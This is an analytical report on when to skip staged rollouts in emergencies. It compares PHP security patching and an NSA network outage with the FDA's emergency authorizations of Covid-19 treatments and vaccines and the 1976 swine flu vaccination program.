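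Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded at the end of October that mass website break-ins had largely been averted. The security analyst Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches, and thought the public attack code did not work because the flaws were very hard to exploit.

Fast patching probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched, partly because PHP no longer updates its older versions. If so, attackers still had plenty of targets, and the difficulty of the attack must have protected many of them. That was hard to know on October 21, when a video already showed Calif's attack working. Publishing the fix to everyone at once was the right choice on the evidence available then.

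Researchers soon found a third flaw, but Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that the maintainers did not issue an emergency patch for it. Sanabria described it as reportedly less of a concern. Sorting flaws this way reserves emergency procedures for urgent cases, which CrowdStrike had failed to do with its detection rules.

### The outage at the National Security Agency

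The harm from installing the PHP patches became visible on Tuesday, November 17, when the internal network that US National Security Agency (NSA) employees use to share classified information began to fail. The agency staggered employees' arrivals and closed its headquarters to most of them by the evening. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days.

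Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to the PHP patches, which had "caused some of these systems to not come back up." A person familiar with the situation confirmed this in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). The agency spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance," according to *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since installing a patch is maintenance. Neither makes clear how far haste was to blame, and the patches were already 27 days old.

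Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed the pace more directly. He said AI was finding flaws so fast that companies and agencies felt pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once," on systems not built for it. This is plausible, but the other outages that week are weak evidence for it, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures at companies and government agencies were unrelated and had different causes.

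An internal classified network is also a good candidate for patching in stages. Sanabria advised organizations to patch internet-facing websites first and to treat other PHP systems as low risk unless untrusted networks can reach them. A spy agency has to worry about insiders and foreign intelligence services, so it can't wait indefinitely. But it could update a few servers, restart them and check that staff can log in before updating the rest. If the NSA updated many servers at once, it gave up that check for a modest gain in speed.

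The damage was limited. The agency said its most important work continued, and the network was mostly back to normal by Friday. Three days of disruption would be reasonable if it prevented a foreign break-in, though nobody has shown that one was likely. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) quotes Clayton predicting further "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service."

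### When skipping the stages is right

The choice depends on how fast attackers are breaking in and how hard it is to undo a bad patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 servers and could test a patch on a few of them for a day. Each break-in costs $50,000. Attackers break into 10 unpatched servers an hour if attacks are under way and one every ten hours otherwise. The patch has a 2% chance of crashing every server that gets it. Undoing it costs $500 per server if the company can do it remotely and $10,000 if technicians have to repair each machine by hand. In the table, a day's test always catches a bad patch.

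| Situation | Expected loss from testing for a day | Expected loss from patching all at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks under way, remote reversal | $12 million | $1 million | Patch all at once |
| Attacks under way, repair by hand | $12 million | $20 million | Test first |
| Few attacks, remote reversal | $0.12 million | $1 million | Test first |
| Few attacks, repair by hand | $0.12 million | $20 million | Test first |

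With these figures, the company should skip the first stage only when attacks are under way and it can easily reverse a bad patch. Much faster attacks could justify skipping it even if a bad patch would be hard to reverse. At 100 break-ins an hour, a day of testing would cost $120 million, far more than the $20 million risk of repairs by hand.

cPanel, whose software many companies use to manage web hosting, skipped its stages in April 2026. It normally offers its software in five tiers, so that cautious customers can wait while others try new versions. On April 28, about 28 hours after it had confirmed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login, it published the fix to all five at once. Attackers used the flaw to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so holding back the cautious customers would have left them exposed to a serious threat.

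On April 30, Cloudflare added a firewall rule that blocked attacks on the flaw before they reached its customers' servers, while hosting companies were still installing the patch (webhosting.today, 2026). Companies behind the firewall could therefore test the patch for longer. Cloudflare can remove such a rule quickly if it blocks legitimate traffic.

A much shorter test is often possible too. In the example, testing for two hours during an attack would cost about $1 million. That is no more than the expected loss from patching everything at once if the patch is easy to reverse, and a twentieth of the expected loss if technicians would have to repair the servers by hand. Two hours would not reveal a slow or rare fault, but it would have been long enough to catch CrowdStrike's.

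## Emergency authorization of Covid-19 treatments

A company that installs a bad software patch usually finds out within hours because computers crash, but a doctor who gives a new drug to one Covid-19 patient learns almost nothing about the drug from that patient's recovery or death. Most patients recover without the drug, and some die despite the best care. Finding out whether it works requires comparing patients who got it with similar patients who did not.

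In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, authorized two Covid-19 treatments before anyone had made that comparison properly. They were hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered, which contains antibodies against the virus. Large trials later found that neither meaningfully reduced deaths among hospital patients.

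### How an emergency use authorization works

The legal basis is section 360bbb-3 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. The process has five steps:

1. A cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. For an epidemic, this is the secretary of health and human services.
2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations.
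3. FDA consults the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two other health agencies, as far as time allows.
4. FDA checks the product against the legal criteria.
5. FDA issues a letter that states who may use the product, for what, and on what conditions.

A potential emergency is enough to allow emergency use authorization. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page gives the example of New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, which the health secretary determined to be a potential emergency in August 2025.

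The criteria in the fourth step are that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective," that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative is available. FDA has to consider all the scientific evidence, including controlled trials "if available." If there are none, laboratory and animal studies can count. For ordinary approval, a drug's maker must supply substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA's guidance on the process, describes "may be effective" as a lower standard. The Covid-19 vaccines, which FDA authorized under the same law, had much stronger evidence behind them than the law required.

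For an unapproved product, FDA must make sure, as far as practicable, that doctors and patients know the main risks and benefits and how much remains unknown. Patients must also know that they can refuse. FDA must arrange for reports of side effects and require the manufacturer to keep records. It may also limit who gives or receives the product, and it may, but need not, require someone to collect data on whether the product works. For a drug already approved for another disease, as hydroxychloroquine was, even reporting side effects is optional.

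The FDA has to review each authorization periodically. It can revise or revoke one if the emergency ends, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public safety requires it. Patients who have already started treatment may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary.

An EUA therefore provides interim safeguards with a legal basis: a restricted group of users, some monitoring and a way to withdraw the product. But authorized use does not legally count as a clinical investigation, so thousands of doctors can follow every rule without learning whether the product works. To address this, FDA's guidance encourages manufacturers to run controlled trials alongside an EUA or instead of one.

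### Hydroxychloroquine

The health secretary declared on March 27, 2020, that circumstances justified emergency use of Covid-19 drugs. The next day, FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine. In the authorization letter, FDA (2020) described the basis for their use abroad as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series." Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement with chloroquine but did not specify the comparison group. A French report on 20 patients found that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus, compared with a group that was not chosen at random. FDA reasoned that less virus might well mean better recovery.

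The authorization covered only drugs from the national stockpile, and only hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kg and could not join a clinical trial. These limits were sensible because both drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, which hospital staff could monitor. Widespread prescribing was also already making the drugs harder to get for patients who took them for approved uses and for researchers who wanted to run trials.

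The weak point was the collection of evidence. FDA's letter required reports on patients' outcomes only "if and when a system is established." The government set up an online form, but few doctors used it. By late May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million week-long courses of hydroxychloroquine. In the memo explaining its later reversal, FDA (2020) reported having outcomes for 1,763 patients, or about one for every 1,360 courses. It did not know how many courses had reached hospitals. Of the patients with a reported outcome, 31.7% had died, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had saved lives, caused deaths or made no difference.

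Reports of side effects had the same defect. By May 6, the FDA had found 109 cases of serious heart problems in people who had taken either drug for Covid-19, 25 of them fatal. But 92 of these people had also taken another medicine that affects heart rhythm in the same way. The FDA also could not calculate a rate because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs.

FDA's reviewers also reexamined the laboratory studies. The case for the drugs had rested on their concentration in the lungs being high compared with the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish. The reviewers concluded that the right comparison was with the concentration of free drug in a patient's blood, outside the cells. By that measure, the authorized doses were far too low to act against the virus, and doses high enough to do so would be toxic. The reviewers reached this conclusion without new patients, by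 rereading publications that FDA had relied on in March. A more careful reading in March might have prevented the authorization, or at least made FDA much less hopeful.

The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. Its reasons included the dosing problem and the heart risks, but the most persuasive new evidence came from a British trial called RECOVERY.

### The RECOVERY trial

Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) ran RECOVERY at 176 British hospitals and kept it simple. A doctor entered a patient's details on a website, which assigned the patient at random to usual care or to usual care plus one of the treatments under test. It assigned twice as many patients to usual care as to each treatment. Staff filled in one online form when the patient left the hospital, died or reached day 28, and the researchers took further information from routine health records. The trial used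 no placebos and required no extra laboratory tests. An independent committee looked at the results about every two weeks, so that the trial could stop testing a treatment as soon as the results were clear. About 15% of all Covid-19 patients in British hospitals during the trial period took part.

Between March 25 and June 5, the trial assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 421 patients in the hydroxychloroquine group (27.0%) and 790 in the usual-care group (25.0%) had died.

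In the trial, patients given hydroxychloroquine had about 19 more deaths per 1,000 than patients who were not. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 46 more. The trial therefore does not prove that hydroxychloroquine killed anyone, but it does rule out the benefit people had hoped for, since a drug that cut deaths by a fifth would have saved 50 patients per 1,000.

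Other results suggest some harm. Patients on hydroxychloroquine typically spent 16 days in the hospital, compared with 13 under usual care. Among those not on a ventilator at the start, 30.7% went on to need one or died, compared with 26.9% under usual care, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. But Horby and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons. The doctors also knew who was taking the drug, which may have influenced when they used a ventilator or sent someone home, though it is much less likely to have biased the death counts.

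RECOVERY tested only hospital patients, most of whom had been ill for more than a week. People who took hydroxychloroquine early, at home, might have responded differently. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports on high-risk patients outside the hospital, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug helped them avoid hospitalization or death. Seven of 190 patients on the drug were hospitalized or died, compared with six of 194 under usual care, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Patients on the drug did recover about two days sooner, though they knew they were taking it.

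### Convalescent plasma

Plasma reached far more patients before its authorization than an experimental treatment ordinarily would. According to *Convalescent Plasma for Treating COVID-19*, the Mayo Clinic enrolled about 90,000 patients in an expanded access program, which lets seriously ill people try an unapproved treatment outside a trial. The program had no control group, so researchers could compare plasma recipients only with one another or with patients elsewhere, who might have differed in many ways.

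FDA authorized convalescent plasma for hospital patients on August 23, 2020. BioPharm International's *FDA Issues EUA for COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* notes that this followed a report of concerns at NIH about insufficient data. FDA's reviewer concluded that plasma met the "may be effective" criterion, a legal standard so low that the decision was arguably lawful. FDA acknowledged that the evidence did not come from well-controlled randomized trials, called for more of them, and stated that plasma should not become the new standard of care. Nine days after the authorization, NIH's *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel's Statement on the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) confirmed that no adequate randomized trial had yet shown plasma to be safe and effective.

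FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, made a much stronger claim to the public at the White House briefing where he announced the authorization. He suggested that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 severely ill patients. The health magazine POZ reports that he later apologized. Within two days he called the criticism "entirely justified" and explained that the data showed a relative reduction in risk, not an absolute one.

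If 24 of every 100 patients would die without plasma, about the rate RECOVERY later found among hospital patients, a relative reduction of 35% would save about eight of them. The same relative reduction would save 35 of every 100 only if all 100 would otherwise die. Even the corrected claim was too strong, because the program had no untreated group and so could not show that plasma caused any reduction.

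RECOVERY also tested plasma, from May 2020 to January 2021. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, report that 1,399 of 5,795 patients assigned plasma died within 28 days, as did 1,408 of 5,763 under usual care, or 24% of each group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates runs from 0.93 to 1.07, so plasma may have cut deaths by a few percent, but not by close to 35%. *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19* pooled this result with those of other randomized trials, covering 16,477 patients in all, and found much the same.

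### How early access destroys evidence

An Argentine study shows that a comparison can look convincing even when it is useless as evidence. *Risk factors for COVID-19 mortality* followed 3,529 patients with pneumonia at 215 hospitals in Buenos Aires Province, where a central program supplied plasma without randomizing patients. Of the 868 who received it, 25.5% died, compared with 38.0% of the rest, a relative reduction of about a third and close to Hahn's figure. A doctor who had seen only those numbers might well have thought it wrong to withhold plasma from anyone.

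The gap most likely arose because the two groups differed from the start. In that study, 26.3% of patients on ordinary wards died, compared with 61.4% of those on ventilators, so even a moderate preference for giving plasma to healthier patients could have produced a large gap. Patients also had to live long enough to receive plasma, and anyone who died on the first day counted as untreated. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was likely to survive.

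Early access worsens the problem by making proper trials harder to run. A patient who can have the treatment for certain has little reason to join a trial that may assign usual care instead. A doctor who believes in the treatment will hesitate to let a computer decide who gets it. Some critics of the plasma authorization feared that trials would lose volunteers in this way. The FDA urged doctors to keep enrolling patients in trials but did not make access depend on enrollment.

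US reports on hydroxychloroquine covered 1,763 treated patients, slightly more than the 1,561 in RECOVERY, but RECOVERY also randomly assigned 3,155 patients to a comparison group. The main US government trial in hospital patients, ORCHID, was well designed and had a placebo, which RECOVERY lacked, but it planned to enroll only 510 people.

Doctors who set out to fill the gap in evidence did so quickly. The RECOVERY trial had a result on hydroxychloroquine 72 days after the first patient joined that comparison. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that eleven days later its investigators announced that dexamethasone, an inexpensive steroid, did reduce deaths. Because the hospitals, the website and the forms were already in place, testing another drug added little work.

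Randomizing a small share of the Mayo Clinic's plasma patients could have achieved something similar. If 25% of patients die under usual care, a trial needs about 6,300 people, or 7% of the 90,000 in the program, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 22%. Half of the 6,300 would have gone without plasma, and if plasma had been that effective, about 95 of them would have died for lack of it. That is a serious harm, and it explains why some doctors refuse to randomize. But giving tens of thousands of people an ineffective treatment while believing that it works is also harmful. And when a treatment is scarce, some patients will go without it anyway, so choosing them by lot causes no additional deaths and produces the evidence.

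The same idea could apply to early access to AI models. Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners for their reach, so Mosk had to compare them with Chinese companies that differed in other ways. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and then compare how many flaws the admitted and unadmitted groups fixed.

### Was early access worth it?

The defense of the two authorizations begins with urgency, because dying patients could not wait for a trial to finish. Covid-19 had killed more than 170,000 people in the United States by the time of the plasma decision, as Heidt reports in *FDA Gives Plasma Go-Ahead to Treat COVID-19, Experts Skeptical*. When FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, there was no approved treatment. The drug was also cheap, and doctors had decades of experience with it.

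FDA's decision on hydroxychloroquine also looks better compared with its alternatives. Rick Bright, who had requested the authorization as head of the government's agency for medical countermeasures, lost his job soon afterward. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, this was allegedly because he had resisted demands for much broader access. Bright praised FDA officials for limiting use to hospitals. If the realistic choice was between a narrow authorization and a broad one, the narrow one probably prevented some harm.

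Finally, the process for withdrawing the authorization worked. The FDA revoked it ten days after RECOVERY announced its result. Few of the cases in earlier sections show a regulator changing its mind so clearly.

Yet the evidence behind that decision came mostly from another country. Without such evidence, a regulator's power to revoke an authorization is of little use, because it can't learn when to use it. If British hospitals had also given out the drug without randomizing patients, FDA would have had only its dosing analysis, some small trials and a set of observational studies. It reviewed eleven of those studies and found their results inconsistent. A much larger one, based on an international registry, appeared on May 22 and was retracted two weeks later.

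Doctors could also still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on their own judgment after the revocation, because it kept its approval for malaria, lupus and arthritis. FDA later reissued the plasma authorization, so plasma remained available too.

The argument that patients had no alternative is weaker than it first appears. Patients who did not get hydroxychloroquine still got oxygen, nursing and other hospital care, and three quarters of RECOVERY's usual-care patients were alive after 28 days. An untested drug can leave a patient worse off than usual care alone. A trial also does not force every patient to wait, since those assigned to the drug start it right away.

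The value of early use therefore depends largely on the risk of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one untested drug in ten cuts the death rate from 25% to 22%, one in ten raises it to 28%, and the other eight do nothing. Giving a million patients one of these drugs, chosen at random, would save no lives on average. Testing the drug first, then giving it to a million later patients only if it worked, would save 30,000 lives one time in ten, or 3,000 on average. But if doctors could be sure that none of the drugs was harmful, immediate use would also save 3,000 lives on average, without making patients wait for a trial.

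Hydroxychloroquine's long record seemed to put it in the safer group, but FDA noted in its March letter that researchers had studied the drug's safety only for its approved uses. Very sick Covid-19 patients, many with heart disease, were not typical malaria or lupus patients. Because so little was known about the drug's benefits or harms, its best use in March 2020 was inside a trial like RECOVERY. FDA allowed emergency use only for patients who could not join a trial, but that condition could not do much good unless the government also opened a simple trial in enough hospitals for most patients to have the choice.

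## Emergency vaccination in 1976 and 2020–21

A patient dying of Covid-19 may reasonably take a poorly tested drug, because the disease is the greater danger. Vaccines go to healthy people, most of whom would never have become seriously ill, so even a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. In 1976 the US government hurried a new vaccine to a large part of the population because it feared a swine flu pandemic, which never came. It did so again for Covid-19, which had killed about 300,000 Americans by the time the first vaccine was authorized in December 2020.

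### How a possibility became a commitment

In early 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. Doctors confirmed about a dozen cases, one of them fatal, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 men had been infected. The virus resembled the one that killed roughly half a million Americans in 1918, and few people under 50 had any protection against it.

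*The Swine Flu Affair*, a review by Neustadt and Fineberg that the next health secretary commissioned, traces how the warning grew as it moved up the government. On March 10, a committee of vaccine experts met at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued over numbers in the meeting. Three days later, CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility." Two days after that, the health secretary told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976." No new evidence had arrived in between. On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

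Sencer's memo gave the government two weeks to decide. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilized eggs, and they would soon have slaughtered the roosters needed to fertilize more. That was a good reason to order the vaccine quickly, but it didn't affect when vaccinations should start, and Sencer combined the two steps into a single decision. One of Ford's advisers called the memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if the president rejected it.

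Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it. The committee never answered him. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, proposed storing the doses and training volunteers to give them as soon as the virus reappeared. CDC replied that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, plus two weeks for immunity to develop, while the virus could spread nationwide in less than two months. The government went ahead with mass vaccination. CDC's objection was serious, though some state officials later said they could have finished vaccinating in six weeks to two months.

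The right choice depended on how likely a pandemic still was. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, the program would save 2,500 lives on average. At a 0.1% chance, it would save 25, about as many people as the vaccine's side effects probably killed. By October, the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, so the chance was surely much lower than in March, but the plan set no threshold below which the government should stop.

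Congress's auditors later recommended fixed points for reevaluating any program that rests on very limited evidence. Sencer answered that officials had reconsidered three times. *Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's review, argues that dates alone would not have helped, because nobody had written down the assumptions a review should test. It suggests that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine in March and made its use depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. That would have kept most of the benefit of moving early, if the states could vaccinate as fast as they claimed.

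Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the program they ran. They argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, and that $137 million was a small price next to the cost of a pandemic. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. They also regret the president's prominent role, which made the program harder to change or stop.

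### The side effect that ended the program

Vaccination began on October 1 and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. On October 11, three elderly people with heart disease died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, although tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some vaccinated people were bound to die just after a shot. Neustadt and Fineberg think CDC should have told the public this before the program started.

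The next alarm, in November, was real. A Minnesota doctor who had just heard on an educational cassette that flu shots might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually spreads upward from the legs and is occasionally fatal, reported a patient with it. CDC showed no interest in just one case, but within a week Minnesota had three more, and reports came in from Alabama and New Jersey. CDC then surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs that vaccinated people were at higher risk. On December 16 the government suspended the program, which never resumed on a large scale.

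*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, the main study of the outbreak, counted 1,098 patients with the syndrome over four months, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. It put the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or up to about 450 extra cases among 45 million people. CDC's early estimate of the risk of death was one in 2 million, which implies about 22 deaths. The Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review Committee later concluded that the evidence favored a causal link in adults.

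Stopping the 1976 vaccinations was right because the virus was not spreading, so the vaccine was preventing almost no illness. Sencer and Millar point out that if the virus had been spreading, its danger would have far exceeded the vaccine's risk of paralysis. The monitoring worked well, but it could detect that risk only because millions of people had already been vaccinated.

### A higher bar for vaccines in 2020

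In 2020 the government separated the two steps that Sencer had combined. It paid for millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccine before anyone knew whether they worked, but their use depended on the results of large trials.

By law, a vaccine needs to meet only the same "may be effective" standard as a treatment to get an emergency use authorization. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked for much more, on the grounds that millions of healthy people would receive the product. The main requests were:

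- The vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.
- Half of the participants should have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose.
- Well over 3,000 vaccinated people should have at least a month of follow-up for serious side effects.
- The placebo group should generally include at least five severe cases of Covid-19, to help check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse.

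The agency also wanted companies to continue their trials after authorization and to monitor people who got the vaccine outside them.

FDA officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months left time to notice and investigate them. It was also the shortest period that could show whether protection was fading after the first strong immune response. Ordinary approval usually requires six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for emergency use. Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*, reports that Peter Marks, the head of FDA's vaccine center, listed Guillain-Barré syndrome first among the harms the agency wanted to detect.

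Most of the 1976 cases appeared within six weeks, but a longer wait does not help if the trial is too small to include a single case.

### Who pressed for less, and what the wait cost

The two-month rule made authorization before the November 2020 presidential election very unlikely. A report by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the White House held up the guidance for weeks. Stephen Hahn, then FDA's commissioner, told the subcommittee that White House chief of staff Mark Meadows and others had objected to requiring 60 days of data, and that aides to the health secretary had questioned whether that much was appropriate. President Trump called the guidance "a political move." Hahn refused to change it because any change would become public and reduce confidence in the vaccines.

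On October 6, FDA published the standard in briefing papers for an advisory meeting, without asking the White House's permission. Meadows approved the full guidance later that day. Two unnamed administration officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), but their account is hard to reconcile with Hahn's. The manufacturers, who had the most to gain from a lower standard, supported FDA, as Pharmaceutical Executive reported.

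The rule delayed the first vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, by a few weeks at most. Pfizer announced that the vaccine worked on November 9, applied on November 20, once it had the two months of data, and received authorization on December 11. The results might have come somewhat earlier, because STAT reported that Pfizer had dropped a planned first look after 32 cases and had left samples untested for a time while it discussed the change with FDA. If Pfizer could have applied in late October, the total delay was about four weeks. FDA was also somewhat flexible, as Marks said that a median of seven weeks would be acceptable, according to Mezher (2020), in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*.

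### What the Pfizer-BioNTech trial could and could not show

About 43,500 people joined the trial, and half of them, chosen at random, received a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group developed Covid-19. Because the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine's efficacy can be estimated as 1 − 8/162, or about 95%. The lower end of the 95% interval was about 90%, three times the minimum that FDA had set for it. A flaw in the trial is unlikely to explain so large a difference between the groups.

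The evidence on rare harms was much weaker. If none of the roughly 21,700 vaccinated people had a particular side effect, that would only show, by the rule of three, that its rate was probably below about one in 7,200. The table shows how often a group of this size would have revealed each of three side effects seen with other vaccines or in later use.

| Side effect | Approximate rate | Expected cases in 21,700 people | Chance of at least one case |
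|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 vaccine | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Clotting after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, as first reported | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.02 | 2% |
| Heart inflammation in males aged 12 to 29 after a second mRNA dose | 1 in 25,000 | 0.9 | 58% |

The last row assumes that everyone vaccinated was a young male. Only a small share of people in the trial were, so the chance of seeing a case was far lower. A single case would have proved little, since all three conditions occur without vaccination. A company would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a side effect as rare as the one in 1976. FDA therefore had no practical way to rule out such harms in advance, and the safety of the program depended on finding them quickly afterward.

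### The Johnson & Johnson pause and the myocarditis warning

On April 13, 2021, FDA and CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine, which FDA had authorized in February. Among the about 6.8 million people who had received the vaccine, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One of the women had died.

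Critics feared that a pause over a risk of less than one in a million would put people off vaccination. But the agencies had a practical reason to act. Doctors often treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse, so they needed to learn to recognize it. Most Americans could also get a different vaccine, which made the pause much less harmful than it would have been in a country with only one.

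By the end of the ten-day pause, the agencies knew of 15 cases and had found that the risk was concentrated in women under 50, at about seven cases per million doses. They allowed the vaccine again with a warning. In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted it to adults who could not or would not take another Covid-19 vaccine. It revoked the authorization in 2023 at the company's request.

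The same vaccine also raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, a 2024 review, puts the added risk from vaccines of this type at about 5.7 cases per million first doses. For the 1976 vaccine, the review gives 4.9 to 5.9 per million, lower than the usual estimate of about ten. By these figures, the two vaccines carried about the same risk. The syndrome ended the program in 1976 but led only to a warning in 2021, because people were dying of Covid-19 and nobody was dying of swine flu.

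Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, was a problem with the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, mostly in young men after the second dose. Most recovered quickly. By the time the FDA added a warning in June 2021, the CDC had received about 41 reports per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. It estimated that the same million doses would prevent about 560 hospitalizations and six deaths from Covid-19 over four months. The balance favored vaccination, but by far less than for older people, and it depended on how widely the virus was spreading.

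### Lives saved, and lives lost to delay

Estimates of how many deaths Covid-19 vaccines prevented vary widely. A team at Imperial College London calculated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million after allowing for deaths that countries had not recorded as Covid-19. In 2025 a group led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated about 2.5 million through 2024. The two groups made different assumptions about how deadly the virus was and how well the vaccines protected people. Even the lower estimate is far greater than the number of deaths credibly linked to side effects.

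If the vaccines saved so many people, each week of delay meant more deaths, and some critics argue that FDA should have authorized them sooner. The case is strongest for people at high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million nursing-home residents could have had the vaccine four weeks earlier, that 0.5% of them would die of Covid-19 in that time, and that the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. Moving early would save 2,500 lives. An undetected fatal side effect at the trial's upper limit of one in 7,200 would kill about 140 people, so early use would be worth the risk. For a million healthy 20-year-olds, whose chance of dying in those weeks might be one in 100,000, early use would save only five lives, so the same possible side effect would be a good reason to wait.

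This suggests that the FDA could have authorized the vaccine first for the old and the sick, after less follow-up, while it waited for more data on everyone else. But the trial included few very frail people, so its safety limit may not have applied to them. Companies also had few doses ready in the autumn of 2020, which limited how many people an earlier decision could have helped. Krause and Gruber also warned that a shorter follow-up could destroy the credibility of the decision. Nobody knows how many people would have refused a vaccine that appeared just before an election, but a small drop in acceptance could have caused more deaths than four weeks of earlier use would have prevented.

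Challenge trials offered another way to save time. In these trials, researchers deliberately expose a few dozen or a few hundred volunteers to the disease, instead of waiting months for enough of the tens of thousands of people in an ordinary trial to catch it. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed this for Covid-19 in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people later volunteered. Opponents objected that doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became very ill, and that results in healthy young adults might not apply to older people.

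The first objection is weaker than it sounds, since society lets people accept comparable risks to donate a kidney. The practical difficulty was greater, because researchers first had to produce the virus under strict controls and find a suitable dose. The first Covid-19 challenge trial, in Britain, began exposing its 36 volunteers in March 2021, three months after vaccination had started. It could have begun much sooner with an early decision and enough money. But a challenge trial of a few hundred people provides almost no information about uncommon side effects, so the FDA would still have had to require a large safety study or accept more uncertainty.

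### Who pays when a vaccine injures someone

In June 1976 the insurance industry refused to cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, and the makers refused to bottle it without protection. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, insurers feared the cost of defending against many baseless claims more than they feared losing in court. These refusals delayed the program until August, when Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine. The government could still recover money from a negligent company.

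In January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, CDC had already proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. Sencer and Millar recall that the proposal came back with a handwritten note, "This is not a problem." They think the manufacturers' later ultimatum persuaded many people that something was wrong with the vaccine. About 4,000 people eventually filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million.

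The PREP Act, a 2005 law, protected Covid-19 vaccine makers from the start by barring almost all lawsuits over emergency medical products except in cases of willful misconduct. This avoided the delay of 1976 but left injured people with less recourse. They can apply only to a federal compensation program, generally within a year of vaccination. It covers medical bills and lost income that no one else has paid, but not pain and suffering or legal fees. By mid-2024, the program had received more than 13,000 claims related to Covid-19, decided only about a quarter of them, and found very few eligible for payment.

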